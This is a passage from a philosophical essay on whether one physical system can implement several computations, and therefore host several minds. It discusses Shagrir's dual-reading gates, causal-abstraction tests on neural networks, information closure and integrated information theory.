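Even if we could say exactly which causal interactions make a system implement a computation, and so rule out every spurious mapping, the payroll computer might still run C alongside its payroll program. A system whose parts interact in the right way can implement more than one computation, and even a single logic gate can do this.

### One device, two gates

Shagrir describes a device with two inputs and one output, all voltages between 0 and 10. The output is high (above 5 volts) only if both inputs are high. It is low (below 2.5 volts) only if both inputs are low. Otherwise it is in the middle range (2.5 to 5 volts).

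The device computes AND if we count only high voltages as 1 and the rest as 0, but it computes OR if we count middle voltages as 1 too.

| Inputs (in either order) | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
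| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Our reading of Curtis-Trudel's circuit also switched between AND and OR, but only because we swapped the labels on the same two groups of voltages. Shagrir's two readings put the boundary between the groups in different places. Both readings use voltages that the device responds to, hold for every possible input, and are very simple. Chalmers's strong conditionals and a limit on the mapping's complexity would therefore allow both.

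The robust mapping account would reject both the AND and the OR descriptions, at least if we treat the three ranges as different physical states. A low output shows that both inputs were low, but an AND gate's output of 0 doesn't show this. A high output shows that both inputs were high, but an OR gate's output of 1 doesn't. On this account, the device is only a three-valued gate.

### From gates to minds

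Shagrir describes another device that computes AND on both readings. If both its inputs are at 3 volts, it computes 0, 0 → 0 on one reading and 1, 1 → 1 on the other. We can alternate this device with the first one in a row of four, which then computes AND four times on one reading and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. Shagrir concludes that with the right gates, we can build a system that implements both a complex automaton and a different one with the same number of gates and the same amount of memory.

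Shagrir presents a further device as computing XOR (1 if exactly one input is 1) on the first reading and NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) on the second, but no device with these three voltage ranges can do both. If one input is in the middle range and the other is high, XOR requires a high output, which counts as 1 on both readings, but NAND requires an output that counts as 0 on the second.

A fourth range solves the problem.

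| Voltage range | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 1 |
| Highest | 1 | 0 |

Each pair of bits now has its own range, so a gate can compute any function on the first reading and any other on the second. Shagrir allows for gates with more than three ranges, so his argument still holds. This version can even satisfy the robust mapping account, as long as the two computations start from unrelated inputs. The exact range reveals the other computation's bit, but that bit gives no information about the course of the first computation.

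Suppose that some automaton suffices for a mind. Shagrir argues that we could build a system from such gates that implements both this automaton and another that suffices for a mind. The system would have two minds. It could also implement the same automaton twice, in different states, so that one mind sees an entirely red wall while the other sees an entirely blue one. Neither mind would need to be aware of the other's experiences.

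Shagrir claims that the laws of nature permit such a system and that we could probably build the gates. He doesn't claim that every system is like this. He admits that he has no proof, partly because nobody knows what an automaton needs to suffice for a mind.

The result also holds under a stricter theory of implementation that Scheutz proposed in 2001. Scheutz starts from an established physical theory, such as circuit theory, which already sorts physical states into types. He then finds the automaton that captures the system's whole causal structure at that level. Roughly, the system implements this automaton and any simpler one that every system with the same structure must also implement. For Shagrir's first device, the full automaton is a gate with three values. Anything that implements this gate also implements AND and OR, so the device still implements both.

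Shagrir thinks that the possibility of two minds makes computational sufficiency less plausible. The extra mind would be deluded about its surroundings and would have no effect on what the system does. This result is uncomfortable but not contradictory, and someone who already believes that the right computation is enough for a mind could accept that some minds are in this position.

### The multiple-computations theorem

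In *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, Hemmo and Shenker (2022) trace the problem to statistical mechanics, which relates the large-scale properties of matter to the behavior of its particles. A microstate is a system's exact physical state. A macrostate is a set of microstates that share some feature, such as volume. We can group the same microstates in infinitely many ways, and physicists single out certain groupings because those groupings reveal regularities and our senses and instruments respond to them.

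On their analysis, a computation requires a physical process and a choice of which macrostates to call 0 and 1. The laws of physics determine the process but not the choice. They work with the simple mapping account, on which almost any choice will do. They also defend a more modest claim, which they call the multiple-computations theorem: even under stricter accounts, some systems complex enough to compute carry out more than one computation at once. They consider this uncontroversial, and examples like Shagrir's support it.

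If the mind is a computation, and a brain implements several, then each of us should have several minds. Hemmo and Shenker call this the many-minds problem, since each of us seems to have only one. Each computation would belong to the brain as a whole, so the problem isn't just that different parts of a brain do different jobs.

The modest theorem doesn't show that actual brains have this problem. A brain could implement many computations, only one of which is complex enough for a mind. An engineer would have to design four-range gates carefully to support a second complex computation, and we have no particular reason to think neurons happen to work this way.

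### A computer that has processed every input

Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, argues for the much stronger conclusion that if a mind were a computation, the same brain would have a vast number of contradictory minds. His main theorem concerns a program that keeps its input in memory, on a computer with a clock that never repeats a reading. If the input has n bits, the program has 2^n possible runs, and no two ever share a state.

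We can therefore swap any two runs, so that each state of one stands for the corresponding state of the other. The swap doesn't change the rules by which the computer moves from state to state. Stoica concludes that when the computer processes one input, we can just as correctly interpret it as processing any other.

Stoica demonstrates this with a program about coins. Two friends want to share three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin, worth 60 cents in total. The program checks only the split in which one friend gets everything, and it finds a difference of 60 cents. He then applies a decoding rule to this result to get the correct answer for any other split, including the fair ones.

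But the decoding rule does the arithmetic. For every coin that changes hands, it subtracts twice the coin's value from the difference. If the 25-cent coin and a 5-cent coin go to the other friend, the difference is 60 − 50 − 10 = 0, so the split is fair. Anyone who knows the coins could work this out just as easily without the program's result. Stoica acknowledges that his rule is equivalent to undoing the first calculation and doing the new one, but he thinks it still reveals a computation that took place. Aaronson's comparison for the chess-playing waterfall suggests it doesn't, because the computer saves us almost no work.

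The swap also treats each complete state of the computer as a single unit, so it doesn't satisfy Chalmers's requirement that separate components of the automaton correspond to separate physical parts. Stoica rejects any such requirement. He points out that a universal computer can run any program, even though its internal structure differs from that of the machines it simulates. He argues that universal computers would be impossible if implementation depended on internal structure.

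This goes too far, because a two-stage definition like the one Chalmers suggested for virtual memory can allow simulated machines and still exclude decoding rules that do the computing themselves.

Stoica also asks each reader to try an argument on themselves. If every reinterpretation of your brain were a real mind, most of these minds would have very inconsistent beliefs, even if we count only those that remember reading his article. You would almost certainly be one of the inconsistent minds. Since your beliefs are reasonably consistent, he concludes that your mind is not a computation. But this assumes that every reinterpretation is equally genuine. If most are spurious, your brain really implements only a few computations, and the argument gives you no reason to expect your beliefs to be inconsistent.

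### Three ways to run two computations

The simplest way for a system to run two computations is side by side. The text editor and clock program on Chalmers's computer used different parts of its memory, so he could usually change one without affecting the other.

One computation can also simulate another. For example, a laptop might run a program that imitates an old games console, and the imitation console might run a chess game. Under Mallah's simulation principle, if a physical system implements one computation, and that computation implements a second, the system also implements the second. The laptop is therefore running the chess game. Mallah treats this as a property we should expect implementation to have, not as an extra condition. The chess game stops if the imitation console breaks down, but the console can run without the game.

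When two computations come from grouping the same states in different ways, as in the four-range gates, both use the same wires at the same time. We can still affect one without the other, but only with certain voltage changes. For example, moving a wire from the lowest range to the second changes its bit under the second grouping but not under the first.

The payroll computer might run C in any of these ways. If C were a separate program, a technician could notice the extra memory and processor time it used. If the payroll program were simulating C, someone could in principle discover this by studying the program's instructions. But if C depended on a different grouping of the same voltages, the payroll program could look ordinary and account for all the memory in use. We would have to examine the voltages themselves to find C, because the engineers' 0s and 1s group them differently.

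### A mind for each pair

Chalmers accepted in 1996 that one system could have two minds. He imagined a computer running two complex AI programs, and said that we would naturally expect two minds to arise. He therefore suggested that a mind belongs to a pair consisting of a system and an automaton, not to the system alone. On this view, the payroll computer paired with its program has no mind, but the same computer paired with C would have one.

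He used this idea to answer Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a program's instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. From outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but the person inside still doesn't. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

Chalmers replies that the person's brain implements one automaton and the marks on the paper implement another. Although the person moves the marks around, the marks would have changed differently if they had been different, just as neurons or silicon chips would. So we should expect two minds, and the person's not understanding Chinese doesn't show that the other mind doesn't understand it.

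This shows that Searle's example doesn't refute computational sufficiency, but it gives no independent reason to believe that the paper has a mind, which most people find hard to accept. If the person memorized the instructions and worked through them mentally, both computations would run in one brain. Chalmers could still say there were two minds, although only one would normally control what the person says in English.

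The idea of pairs also removes the apparent contradiction in Shagrir's example. No single mind sees a wall as both entirely red and entirely blue, because each experience belongs to a different pair. It is less clear how many pairs to count. Chalmers notes that a brain implements many automata, depending on which part we consider and in how much detail. Suppose a detailed description of your neurons and a slightly simpler one each specify a computation that suffices for your headache. It would be strange if you therefore had two headaches. We could say both pairs have the same mind, but then we need a rule for when two computations differ enough to have different minds. Integrated information theory has a rule against overlapping minds, but most computational theories have no similar rule.

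### The price of choosing one

Anyone who finds extra minds unacceptable needs something that singles out one of a system's computations. Percy's (2024) *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* explains why this is difficult. To say which algorithm a physical system is running, we have to choose where to draw the system's boundary, which of its features are inputs and outputs, and what their states mean. Physics doesn't seem to favor any particular choice.

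We can often let the user choose, but Percy notes that for consciousness this leads back to the regress of interpreters. Computational theories appeal to people because they seem to support three claims: the computation makes a difference to what a system does, any suitable material can run it, and only a modest number of systems are conscious. Percy argues that the arbitrary choices create a trilemma, putting every current theory under pressure to weaken at least one of these claims.

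For example, accepting every grouping as a separate pair allows many more minds, some of which may not affect what the system does. Percy doesn't think the trilemma refutes computational theories as a whole, because some complex algorithms might avoid it.

### Choosing by function

*Review of Physical Computation* describes Piccinini's mechanistic account, on which a computing system is a mechanism whose purpose is to manipulate certain states according to a rule. The states must be medium-independent, so the rule can depend only on certain differences between them. The purpose requirement excludes planetary systems and the weather, medium independence excludes cooking and digestion, and the rule requirement excludes random-number generators.

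*Review of Physical Computation* points out that being a mechanism doesn't set computers apart, since stomachs are mechanisms too. When a device has several possible readings, its purpose matters most. If an engineer installs Shagrir's first device as an AND gate, its function is to compute AND, even though the OR reading is also true of it.

In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, Maley (2023) argues that the mechanistic account either counts too many things as computers or can't count brains as computers without assuming that they compute. A lawn sprinkler, for instance, follows a rule in Piccinini's broad sense. Its input is water at a certain pressure, its internal state is the nozzle's position, and its output is a jet of water. The sprinkler would also work the same if we dyed the water blue, so at least some properties of what it processes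 don't affect how it works.

We could exclude the sprinkler by requiring the rule to concern abstract symbols such as 0 and 1, not physical quantities such as volts or water pressure. This requirement is easy to apply to a calculator, because its designers decided which voltages stand for 1, but nobody made such a decision for neurons. Maley notes that we can assign abstract symbols to physical states however we like, but then whether a natural system computes is no longer objective.

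Counting sprinklers as computers is not a problem for a theory of consciousness, because a sprinkler's rule is far too simple for a mind. The lack of an abstract rule for natural systems is a greater problem for anyone looking for a hidden mind.

Requiring a function also has strange consequences for minds that nobody designed. Evolution presumably gave human brains their functions, so we would still count as computing. But some traits have causes and no purpose, and Maley gives green eyes as an example. If C arose in an animal's brain as a similar by-product, the account would imply that the animal wasn't computing C, even if all the right interactions were taking place. And if functions require a designer or a history of natural selection, a brain that formed by chance would compute nothing. These consequences are strange because it is hard to see why whether someone has a headache should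 depend on what the parts of their brain are for.

### Choosing by what the states represent

Semantic accounts identify a computation partly by what its states represent. Shagrir favors this approach, which has the advantage of excluding rocks, since they don't represent anything. It might also help us determine whether a device computes AND or OR. Suppose we connect the first device to two heat sensors. If voltages above 5 represent "hot", the output shows whether both places are hot. If voltages above 2.5 represent "at least warm", it shows whether either place is at least warm.

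But the sensors could provide both kinds of information at once, so we would need to know which one the device represents. An engineer's intention could settle this for a fire alarm. Piccinini objects that some systems compute without representing anything, and that what a system represents depends on observers. Shagrir accepts the second point for laptops but not for brains.

So a theory of consciousness would need representation that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Shagrir notes that adding meaning to the definition of implementation would defeat the purpose of computational sufficiency, which is to explain minds without assuming that anything already has meaning. A defender could answer that meaning comes from ordinary causal connections, such as the one between a sensor and heat. But then C would have to be connected to the right things. A hidden C with no sensors might represent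 nothing, in which case it would not count as a mind, even if its inner workings closely resembled those of a dreaming brain.

### Choosing by outside causes

Perhaps a system's causal connections to its surroundings can settle which computation matters, without any appeal to meaning. If an output above 2.5 volts moves a robot's arm and a lower one doesn't, that computation seems to be OR. Shagrir replies that the arm's movement can be ambiguous too. If the arm instead moves slowly for middle voltages and quickly for high ones, the robot computes AND when only quick movement counts as 1, and OR when slow movement also counts.

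We could avoid this by specifying particular physical movements as the outputs. But then a robot with metal arms could never run the same computation as a person with flesh arms, although computational theories are supposed to allow this. It would also bring us close to behaviorism, because we would be distinguishing minds mostly by their inputs and outputs.

Hemmo and Shenker argue more generally that an instrument cannot single out one feature of a computer, because the instrument has many features of its own. One may depend on the computer's electromagnetic effects and another on its gravitational effects, so the same instrument responds to two features of the computer. To choose between them, we would need to know which of the instrument's features matters, and using a second instrument to find out would raise the same problem.

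It is also hard to say where the surroundings begin. In one of Percy's examples, a blind person types a math problem into a laptop. A robot reads the problem from the screen, solves it and speaks the answer aloud. We could treat the screen as the laptop's output, but for the person typing, the laptop and robot form one system whose output is the spoken answer.

These arguments are strongest against a view that requires a system to implement exactly one computation. A system's connections to the outside can still explain why one of its minds controls its arm and another doesn't. But this doesn't show that the second mind is absent, just as complete paralysis doesn't show that a person has no mind.

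### Choosing by physics

Hemmo and Shenker think that only physics can single out one computation, and that it can do so only if we give up the idea that minds are computations. They propose that every kind of mental state is identical to a particular physical feature of the brain, much as some philosophers have long identified pain with a certain kind of brain activity. On their view, your experience is one of your brain's countless physical features. That feature is connected to certain features of your laptop, which explains why you see the laptop as running a word processor and not one of its other computations.

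This stops the regress, because an experience doesn't need a further observer to select it. It also applies to minds that nobody designed or uses. A brain that formed by chance would be conscious if it had the right physical feature, regardless of its function. But the payroll computer would need that feature too to be conscious, and implementing C wouldn't be enough. Of the advantages in Percy's trilemma, this view clearly gives up the idea that any suitable material will do. Hemmo and Shenker accept this, and allow us to describe the mind as a computation only when that is convenient.

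They leave it to brain science to discover which physical features are identical to experiences. Scientists would presumably look for features that match what people say they feel. But Stoica points out that we can only interact with a mind that can answer us through the usual channels. If a second mind in the same brain had no control over speech, it couldn't report anything, and scientists who relied on reports could miss the physical feature identical to its pain.

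## What informational measures find in systems whose computation is known

If a second mind in a brain or a computer can't report anything, we would have to find it by measuring the system. We can judge such measurements by trying them on a system whose computation we already know. A measurement might show that the system is computing something, which computation it is running, or whether it is conscious, and these are separate findings. For example, an engineer who finds a regular clock signal in an unknown chip has good evidence that the chip computes, but still doesn't know whether it calculates salaries or plays chess.

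### A chip that runs video games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a computer chip as if it were an animal's brain. They chose the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Visual6502 group had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made it possible to simulate the chip exactly. Jonas and Kording ran ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation, recorded every transistor, and applied standard methods from neuroscience.

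Neuroscientists often infer what a brain area does from what a patient can't do after damage to it. Jonas and Kording therefore disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 186 each stopped only one game when disabled. These belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, but a neuroscientist might have concluded from the results that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors".

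The recordings were misleading too. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel had a certain brightness, much as some neurons respond to particular stimuli. Jonas and Kording examined five of these transistors, and none had a direct connection with the pixel's brightness. They also averaged the activity in different regions of the chip and found rhythms that looked like brain waves but were only by-products of the computation.

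Granger causality, one of the methods applied to the chip, measures prediction directly. Signal A "Granger-causes" signal B if A's past helps to predict B's future even when we already know B's past. Applied to five regions of the chip, the method correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers when the chip ran Pitfall, and it suggested that two independent parts of the instruction decoder were communicating when the chip ran Donkey Kong.

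A method that summarized the activity of all the transistors as six underlying signals did better. Two of the six followed the chip's clock, and another followed whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. Someone who knew nothing about the chip could work out from these signals that it operates in regular steps and uses a memory, which is good evidence that it computes. But none of the methods revealed the rules of Donkey Kong, or even that the chip fetches instructions one at a time and carries them out.

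More data wouldn't have helped, since the simulation already produced about 1.5 gigabytes per second with no noise. An engineer who knew the chip's instruction codes could have read the game's program from the wires as it ran, but the neuroscience methods did not supply those codes. Jonas and Kording note that they could have tested the right hypothesis about the chip's structure fairly easily if they had started with it. For example, someone who knows that chips contain adders can look for one. Someone searching for an unsuspected computation has no such hypothesis to start from.

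Jonas and Kording admit that their test was hard in some ways. They recorded only the start of each game, which already uses many of the chip's functions at once. They would have learned more from disabling transistors if they had also controlled which instructions the chip was executing. Brains are also very different from chips, so these methods may work better on brains. Still, the chip has only one kind of transistor and no randomness, so a general method for discovering computations should work on it.

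### Swapping a neural network's internal states

Researchers who study artificial neural networks have since developed more direct tests. These networks consist of layers of simple units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. Nobody writes the algorithm that a trained network follows, so researchers have to discover it. As with the simulated chip, they can record every unit and change any of them.

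Many of them use causal abstraction. A network counts as implementing an algorithm if we can map the network's states to the algorithm's states so that changing a state in the network has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. This is close to Chalmers's account, because both cover changes that never happen in a normal run.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) use a task in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* in which a network receives four items. The network should answer "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One possible algorithm compares the items in each pair and then checks whether the two results agree.

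To test whether the network follows this algorithm, we pick some units that might hold the result for the left pair. We run the network on two inputs, then copy those units' values from the second run into the first.

| Run | Left pair matches? | Right pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input: A, A, B, C | yes | no | no |
| Second input: D, E, F, F | no | yes | no |
| First input, with the left result from the second | no | no | yes |

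According to the algorithm, the swap should change the answer to "yes". If the network's answer also changes to "yes", the network passes for this pair of inputs. Researchers repeat the test with many pairs and report the proportion the network passes.

The simplest version of causal abstraction gives each variable in the algorithm its own set of units, much like Chalmers's region rule. But networks often spread a piece of information over many units, and one unit may carry several pieces. So researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activity into a new set of variables. They swap the values of these variables, then convert the result back into activity. They usually allow only linear maps, which in this work rotate or reflect the axes on which we plot the activity, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

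### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter and colleagues prove, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that without such a restriction any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for that task. They assume that the set of possible inputs is countable and that no two inputs produce the same state in any layer. They also assume that, for each possible output, every layer has a state that leads to it, and that the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

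Roughly, the proof uses the fact that no two inputs produce the same state in a layer. The state therefore identifies the input, so the map can relabel it with whatever the algorithm would have computed for that input. A swap may create a combination of values that no input produces. Some state always leads to the output the algorithm requires, so the map can assign the combination to that state.

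Putnam's theorem similarly assumes that a rock is never in the same total state twice. But the closest comparison is the input memory that let Chalmers's zero machine implement a prime-tester, because a layer that preserves everything about its input is an input memory.

The new result goes further in one respect, because the network also has to respond correctly when someone changes its internal states. Even this requirement doesn't expose a spurious mapping, because the mapping also determines which physical change counts as, for example, "changing the result for the left pair".

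Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice by training computers to search for them in language models with between 31 million and 410 million adjustable connection strengths. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The algorithm keeps track of which of the two people is the giver. Only the larger models learned the task, but a flexible map could align the algorithm with models of every size. It even achieved a perfect score with untrained models, whose connection strengths were random. Since an untrained model can't do the task, the map must have supplied the algorithm, much as Putnam's mapping does for the rock.

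Two results suggested a difference between real and spurious matches. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map scored almost perfectly before and after that point, while the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance. The flexible map also did badly on names that weren't in its own training data.

This supports the idea that a real implementation allows a simple mapping that continues to work in new cases, but it doesn't establish how simple the mapping has to be. There is evidence that networks encode some concepts in ways that linear maps can't capture, so we could miss real computations if we allowed only linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the network did, which shows that they can perform part of the computation themselves. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is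 no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. The same problem arises when we limit how complex a mapping can be for rocks and waterfalls.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even very simple mappings can have too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every part that might compute XOR.

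Eighty-five sub-networks computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. The units of each sub-network could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which gave 45,543 explanations in all. Two algorithms for XOR were also chosen in advance and searched for in the network. Both passed every swap test, and there were 159 ways of mapping them onto the units.

These mappings only divide a unit's activity into ranges that count as 0 or 1. The results therefore resemble Shagrir's gates, which implement two computations under two simple readings, more than they resemble Putnam's rock. However, some of the 85 sub-networks, though they can compute XOR alone, may not be what produces the answer when the other units are also active. XOR also has only four input combinations, so it gives us few chances to tell one interpretation from another.

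Many explanations still fit when Méloux and colleagues tried larger networks and richer tasks. When they increased the number of units in each hidden layer from two to five, the median number of explanations based on sub-networks rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but using more than four gates brought no clear further reduction. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working sub-networks in its last few layers alone.

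Méloux and colleagues point out that we may not need a unique explanation of a network if we only want to predict or control it. But if a computation C is sufficient for consciousness, and only some of the network's explanations describe C, we would need to know whether those explanations are genuine. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can settle the matter, because a completely different explanation might involve just one more unit.

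### Levels that predict themselves

In swap tests, researchers usually start with an algorithm and look for it in the system. Another approach is to look for a description of the system that lets us predict its future without the finer details. For example, a programmer can predict a computer's next 0s and 1s from its present ones, and knowing the exact voltages wouldn't help. Researchers call this property informational closure.

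Let X be a system's exact state, Y a coarser description of the same state, and Y′ the coarser description at the next step. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) gives the condition as

I(Y′ : X | Y) = 0.

The left-hand side equals H(Y′ | Y) − H(Y′ | X), which is how much learning the exact state X reduces our uncertainty about Y′ when we already know Y.

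Suppose two cells each contain 0 or 1 and swap values at every step, with all four starting states equally likely. If Y is the value in the first cell, it doesn't help predict the next value there, which comes from the second cell. The exact state determines that next value, so knowing it provides 1 bit more information than knowing Y, and the description isn't closed. If Y is instead whether the two cells match, it never changes. Knowing the exact values adds nothing to the prediction, so this description is closed.

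Anderson and Piccinini's third condition involves a similar comparison over the whole course of a computation, while closure covers only the next step. The warming rock therefore passes the closure test when we map its temperatures to 0, 1, 0 and 1.

Closure nevertheless has an important advantage in a search for hidden computations, because we don't have to guess the computation first. Suppose the payroll computer contained a circuit of Shagrir's four-range gates whose outputs feed back as inputs. Each of the two readings would predict its own next state as well as the exact voltages do. We could in principle find this embedded computation by measuring how well every grouping of voltages predicts its own next state, seeing that both readings are closed, and writing down the rules each one follows.

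Trying every grouping is impractical, though. There are 4,140 ways to group eight states, and more than 10 billion ways to group sixteen. Many closed groupings are also uninteresting. For instance, if we put every state into one group, we can predict with certainty that the system will stay in it. Even if we found a complicated closed description, we would still have to decide whether its rules were sufficient for consciousness.

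### A theory of consciousness based on closure

Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2019), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, propose that closure, with one further condition, makes a process conscious. They first observe that we aren't aware of what our individual neurons are doing. A single neuron is noisy, but the average activity of a large group is much more stable. Current averages might therefore be enough to predict future ones without the details of each cell, which could explain why we don't experience those details.

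The further condition excludes processes that are closed only because they have nothing to do with their surroundings. If E is the present state of the surroundings, then a process must have a positive value of

I(Y′ : E) − I(Y′ : E | Y).

The first term measures how much information the surroundings provide about the process's next state. The second measures how much they add once the process's present state is known. On this theory, a process is conscious if and only if it is closed and this value is positive. Its state at a given time is the content of its experience, and the value is its level of consciousness.

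Chang and colleagues use this to explain why some brain processes are unconscious. In a reflex, for example, the response depends on the latest stimulus, which wasn't predictable from the brain's earlier state, so the process isn't closed. Planning and imagination need an internal model that can run without new input, and such a model is more likely to be closed.

However, the definition lets us use any function to group the physical states, so it also applies to the rock. The labels that follow the rock's first three temperatures are 1, 0 and 1. We can work out the rock's current temperature, and therefore its next label, from the height of the sun. If the three temperatures are equally likely, the value is about 0.92 bits. The rock is closed under this mapping, so by this definition it has a small amount of consciousness.

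By the same calculation, a reliable watch that shows hours, minutes and seconds has a value of 15.4 bits, without any contrived mapping. It has 43,200 readings in half a day, and each can be predicted from the previous reading or from other clocks. A supporter of the theory could accept this and say that a human brain has a far higher value. But then the measure depends on how well a process is synchronized with its surroundings, which seems a poor guide to whether it feels anything.

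Closure also doesn't show that a process produces its own next state. A screen showing a live picture of the watch would get the same value, although the watch causes every change on the screen. Chang and colleagues recognize that closure doesn't imply causation and that a system that only copies can satisfy their conditions. They expect this to be rare, because real organisms can observe only part of their surroundings and can't predict most of what they will sense next. They also show that modeling the surroundings can give a higher value than copying what the senses receive. These points are reasonable for animals, but they don't exclude the screen.

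The theory allows several closed processes at different levels of detail to be conscious in the same system, so the payroll program and C could both be conscious. But it doesn't yet include a way to count minds. If two independent processes each satisfy the conditions, so does the pair. Chang and colleagues admit that they can't say whether this makes one mind, two or three, and hope to solve the problem by also requiring integration. They know of only two studies that have examined the relevant properties in nervous tissue, both on the salamander retina.

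### Integrated information

Integration is central to neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. According to this theory, a system's consciousness depends on how its parts affect one another, including what they would do in states they never enter.

To calculate a system's integrated information, we need to know what it would do next from every possible state. We use this to work out how strongly its present state constrains its own past and future. We then imagine cutting the system in two, so that one part no longer influences the other, and calculate again. We do this for every possible cut and find the one that makes the least difference. The difference made by that cut is the system's integrated information, written φ. If some cut makes no difference, φ is zero and the system is just a collection of separate parts.

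The two cells that exchange values have some integrated information, because each one's next value depends on the other. If each cell instead kept its own value, we could separate them without changing anything, so the pair would have none. Whether the cells match stays constant in both cases, so a closed description that tracks only this can't distinguish them. A system in which influence runs in only one direction also has no integrated information, because cutting the unused return path changes nothing.

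According to integrated information theory, a set of units is conscious only if it has more integrated information than any set that overlaps with it. Proponents call such a set a complex and examine how every combination of units within it constrains the others. They hold that the resulting structure determines what the experience is like, and they write the total amount of structure as Φ.

Two systems can therefore go through the same states and have different experiences. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small networks that follow the same table of states and behave identically. In one of their states, the first network forms a complex of three units with a Φ of 21.01, while the others have different structures. All three implement the same ordinary finite-state automaton. But Chalmers wouldn't have to count them as running the same computation, because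 his combinatorial-state automata also specify how the components depend on one another.

The theory also conflicts with Maudlin's premise that experience depends only on present activity. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that even inactive elements count. Putting metal between the gears of the unused machines could therefore affect Olympia's integrated information, even though the arm would move as before.

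### A computer that simulates four logic gates

If computational sufficiency is true, a computer that simulates a conscious system closely enough should be conscious too. Tononi and other supporters of integrated information theory disagree. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) compare simulating a conscious system to simulating a giant star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. They argue that we have to examine the computer's transistors, not the neurons it simulates, to find out whether it is conscious. They suspect that an ordinary computer would divide into many tiny complexes, because each of its elements connects to only a few others.

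Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, simulated a system of four logic gates on a simple general-purpose computer made of 117 gates. The four gates form a complex with a rich structure. The computer reproduces everything they do, but the computer as a whole has zero integrated information. Some small groups of its gates form complexes, but their structures are trivial and unrelated to the simulated system. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) summarizes the result.

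It isn't feasible to calculate the integrated information of even this computer by brute force, because its 117 gates have about 1.7 × 10^35 possible states. But to show that the computer as a whole has none, we only need to find one cut that makes no difference.

The example shows that we can't identify which computation a system is running from its integrated information. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a computer would probably break down into parts this way whatever software it ran. Measuring the payroll computer's integrated information would therefore give much the same result whether or not it was running C. On this theory, though, the material doesn't matter, so a silicon brain could be conscious if its parts were physically connected like those of a natural brain.

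The result in this example follows from the definition of integrated information, so it isn't evidence that simulated brains are unconscious. Someone who accepts computational sufficiency can answer that the definition measures the wrong thing. Experiments can't easily settle this, since a perfect simulation of a person would give the same answers as the person to every question about its experiences. In reply to a related argument, *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) states that healthy adults can check such reports against their own experience, and that a system built to behave the same way might have no experience to check them against. This gives us a reason to trust human reports, but it doesn't show that the simulation's reports are false.

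### Aaronson's objection

A measure of consciousness should at least give sensible answers in clear cases. Aaronson, who devised the waterfall argument about chess, argued on his blog in 2014 that integrated information does not. His example relies on expander graphs, networks in which each unit has only a few connections but splitting the network into two sizable groups always breaks many connections. Engineers can use these networks in error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors. Each extra bit might record whether a few particular message bits contain an even or odd number of 1s.

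A device wired in this way has a lot of integrated information, because every cut disrupts many of its connections, and adding units increases it without limit. By this measure, a large enough device would be more conscious than a human, even if it only encoded messages. Aaronson concluded that integrated information can't be sufficient for consciousness, although he allowed that it might be necessary.

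Tononi accepted the conclusion about such devices and replied that even a large, flat grid of identical logic gates would be conscious, and that we shouldn't rely on our intuition that it wouldn't be. Parts of the brain's visual system have a similar grid-like arrangement, and he thinks they give us our experience of space. Someone staring at a blank wall experiences space without doing anything intelligent.

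Tononi is right that consciousness doesn't require doing something clever. But the wall example involves a person, who we already know is conscious, and it doesn't show that a grid by itself would experience space. Aaronson answered that if a theory gives the wrong result in the cases we are most sure about, we have little reason to believe it in the difficult ones. Tononi's best defense is that the theory explains a lot about human brains, such as why damage to some areas affects consciousness much more than damage to others. But many theories could fit the human evidence equally well and still disagree about the grid, which can't report whether it experiences anything.

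## Encrypted minds as a test of every criterion

Tononi's grid can't report whether it feels anything, but an encrypted mind could constantly report its feelings in a form that only someone with the key could read. Cryptographers can already run programs on encrypted data, so in principle they could run a simulated brain this way. The machine would do everything the original program does, on any input, while appearing to shuffle random numbers.

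### Computing without decrypting

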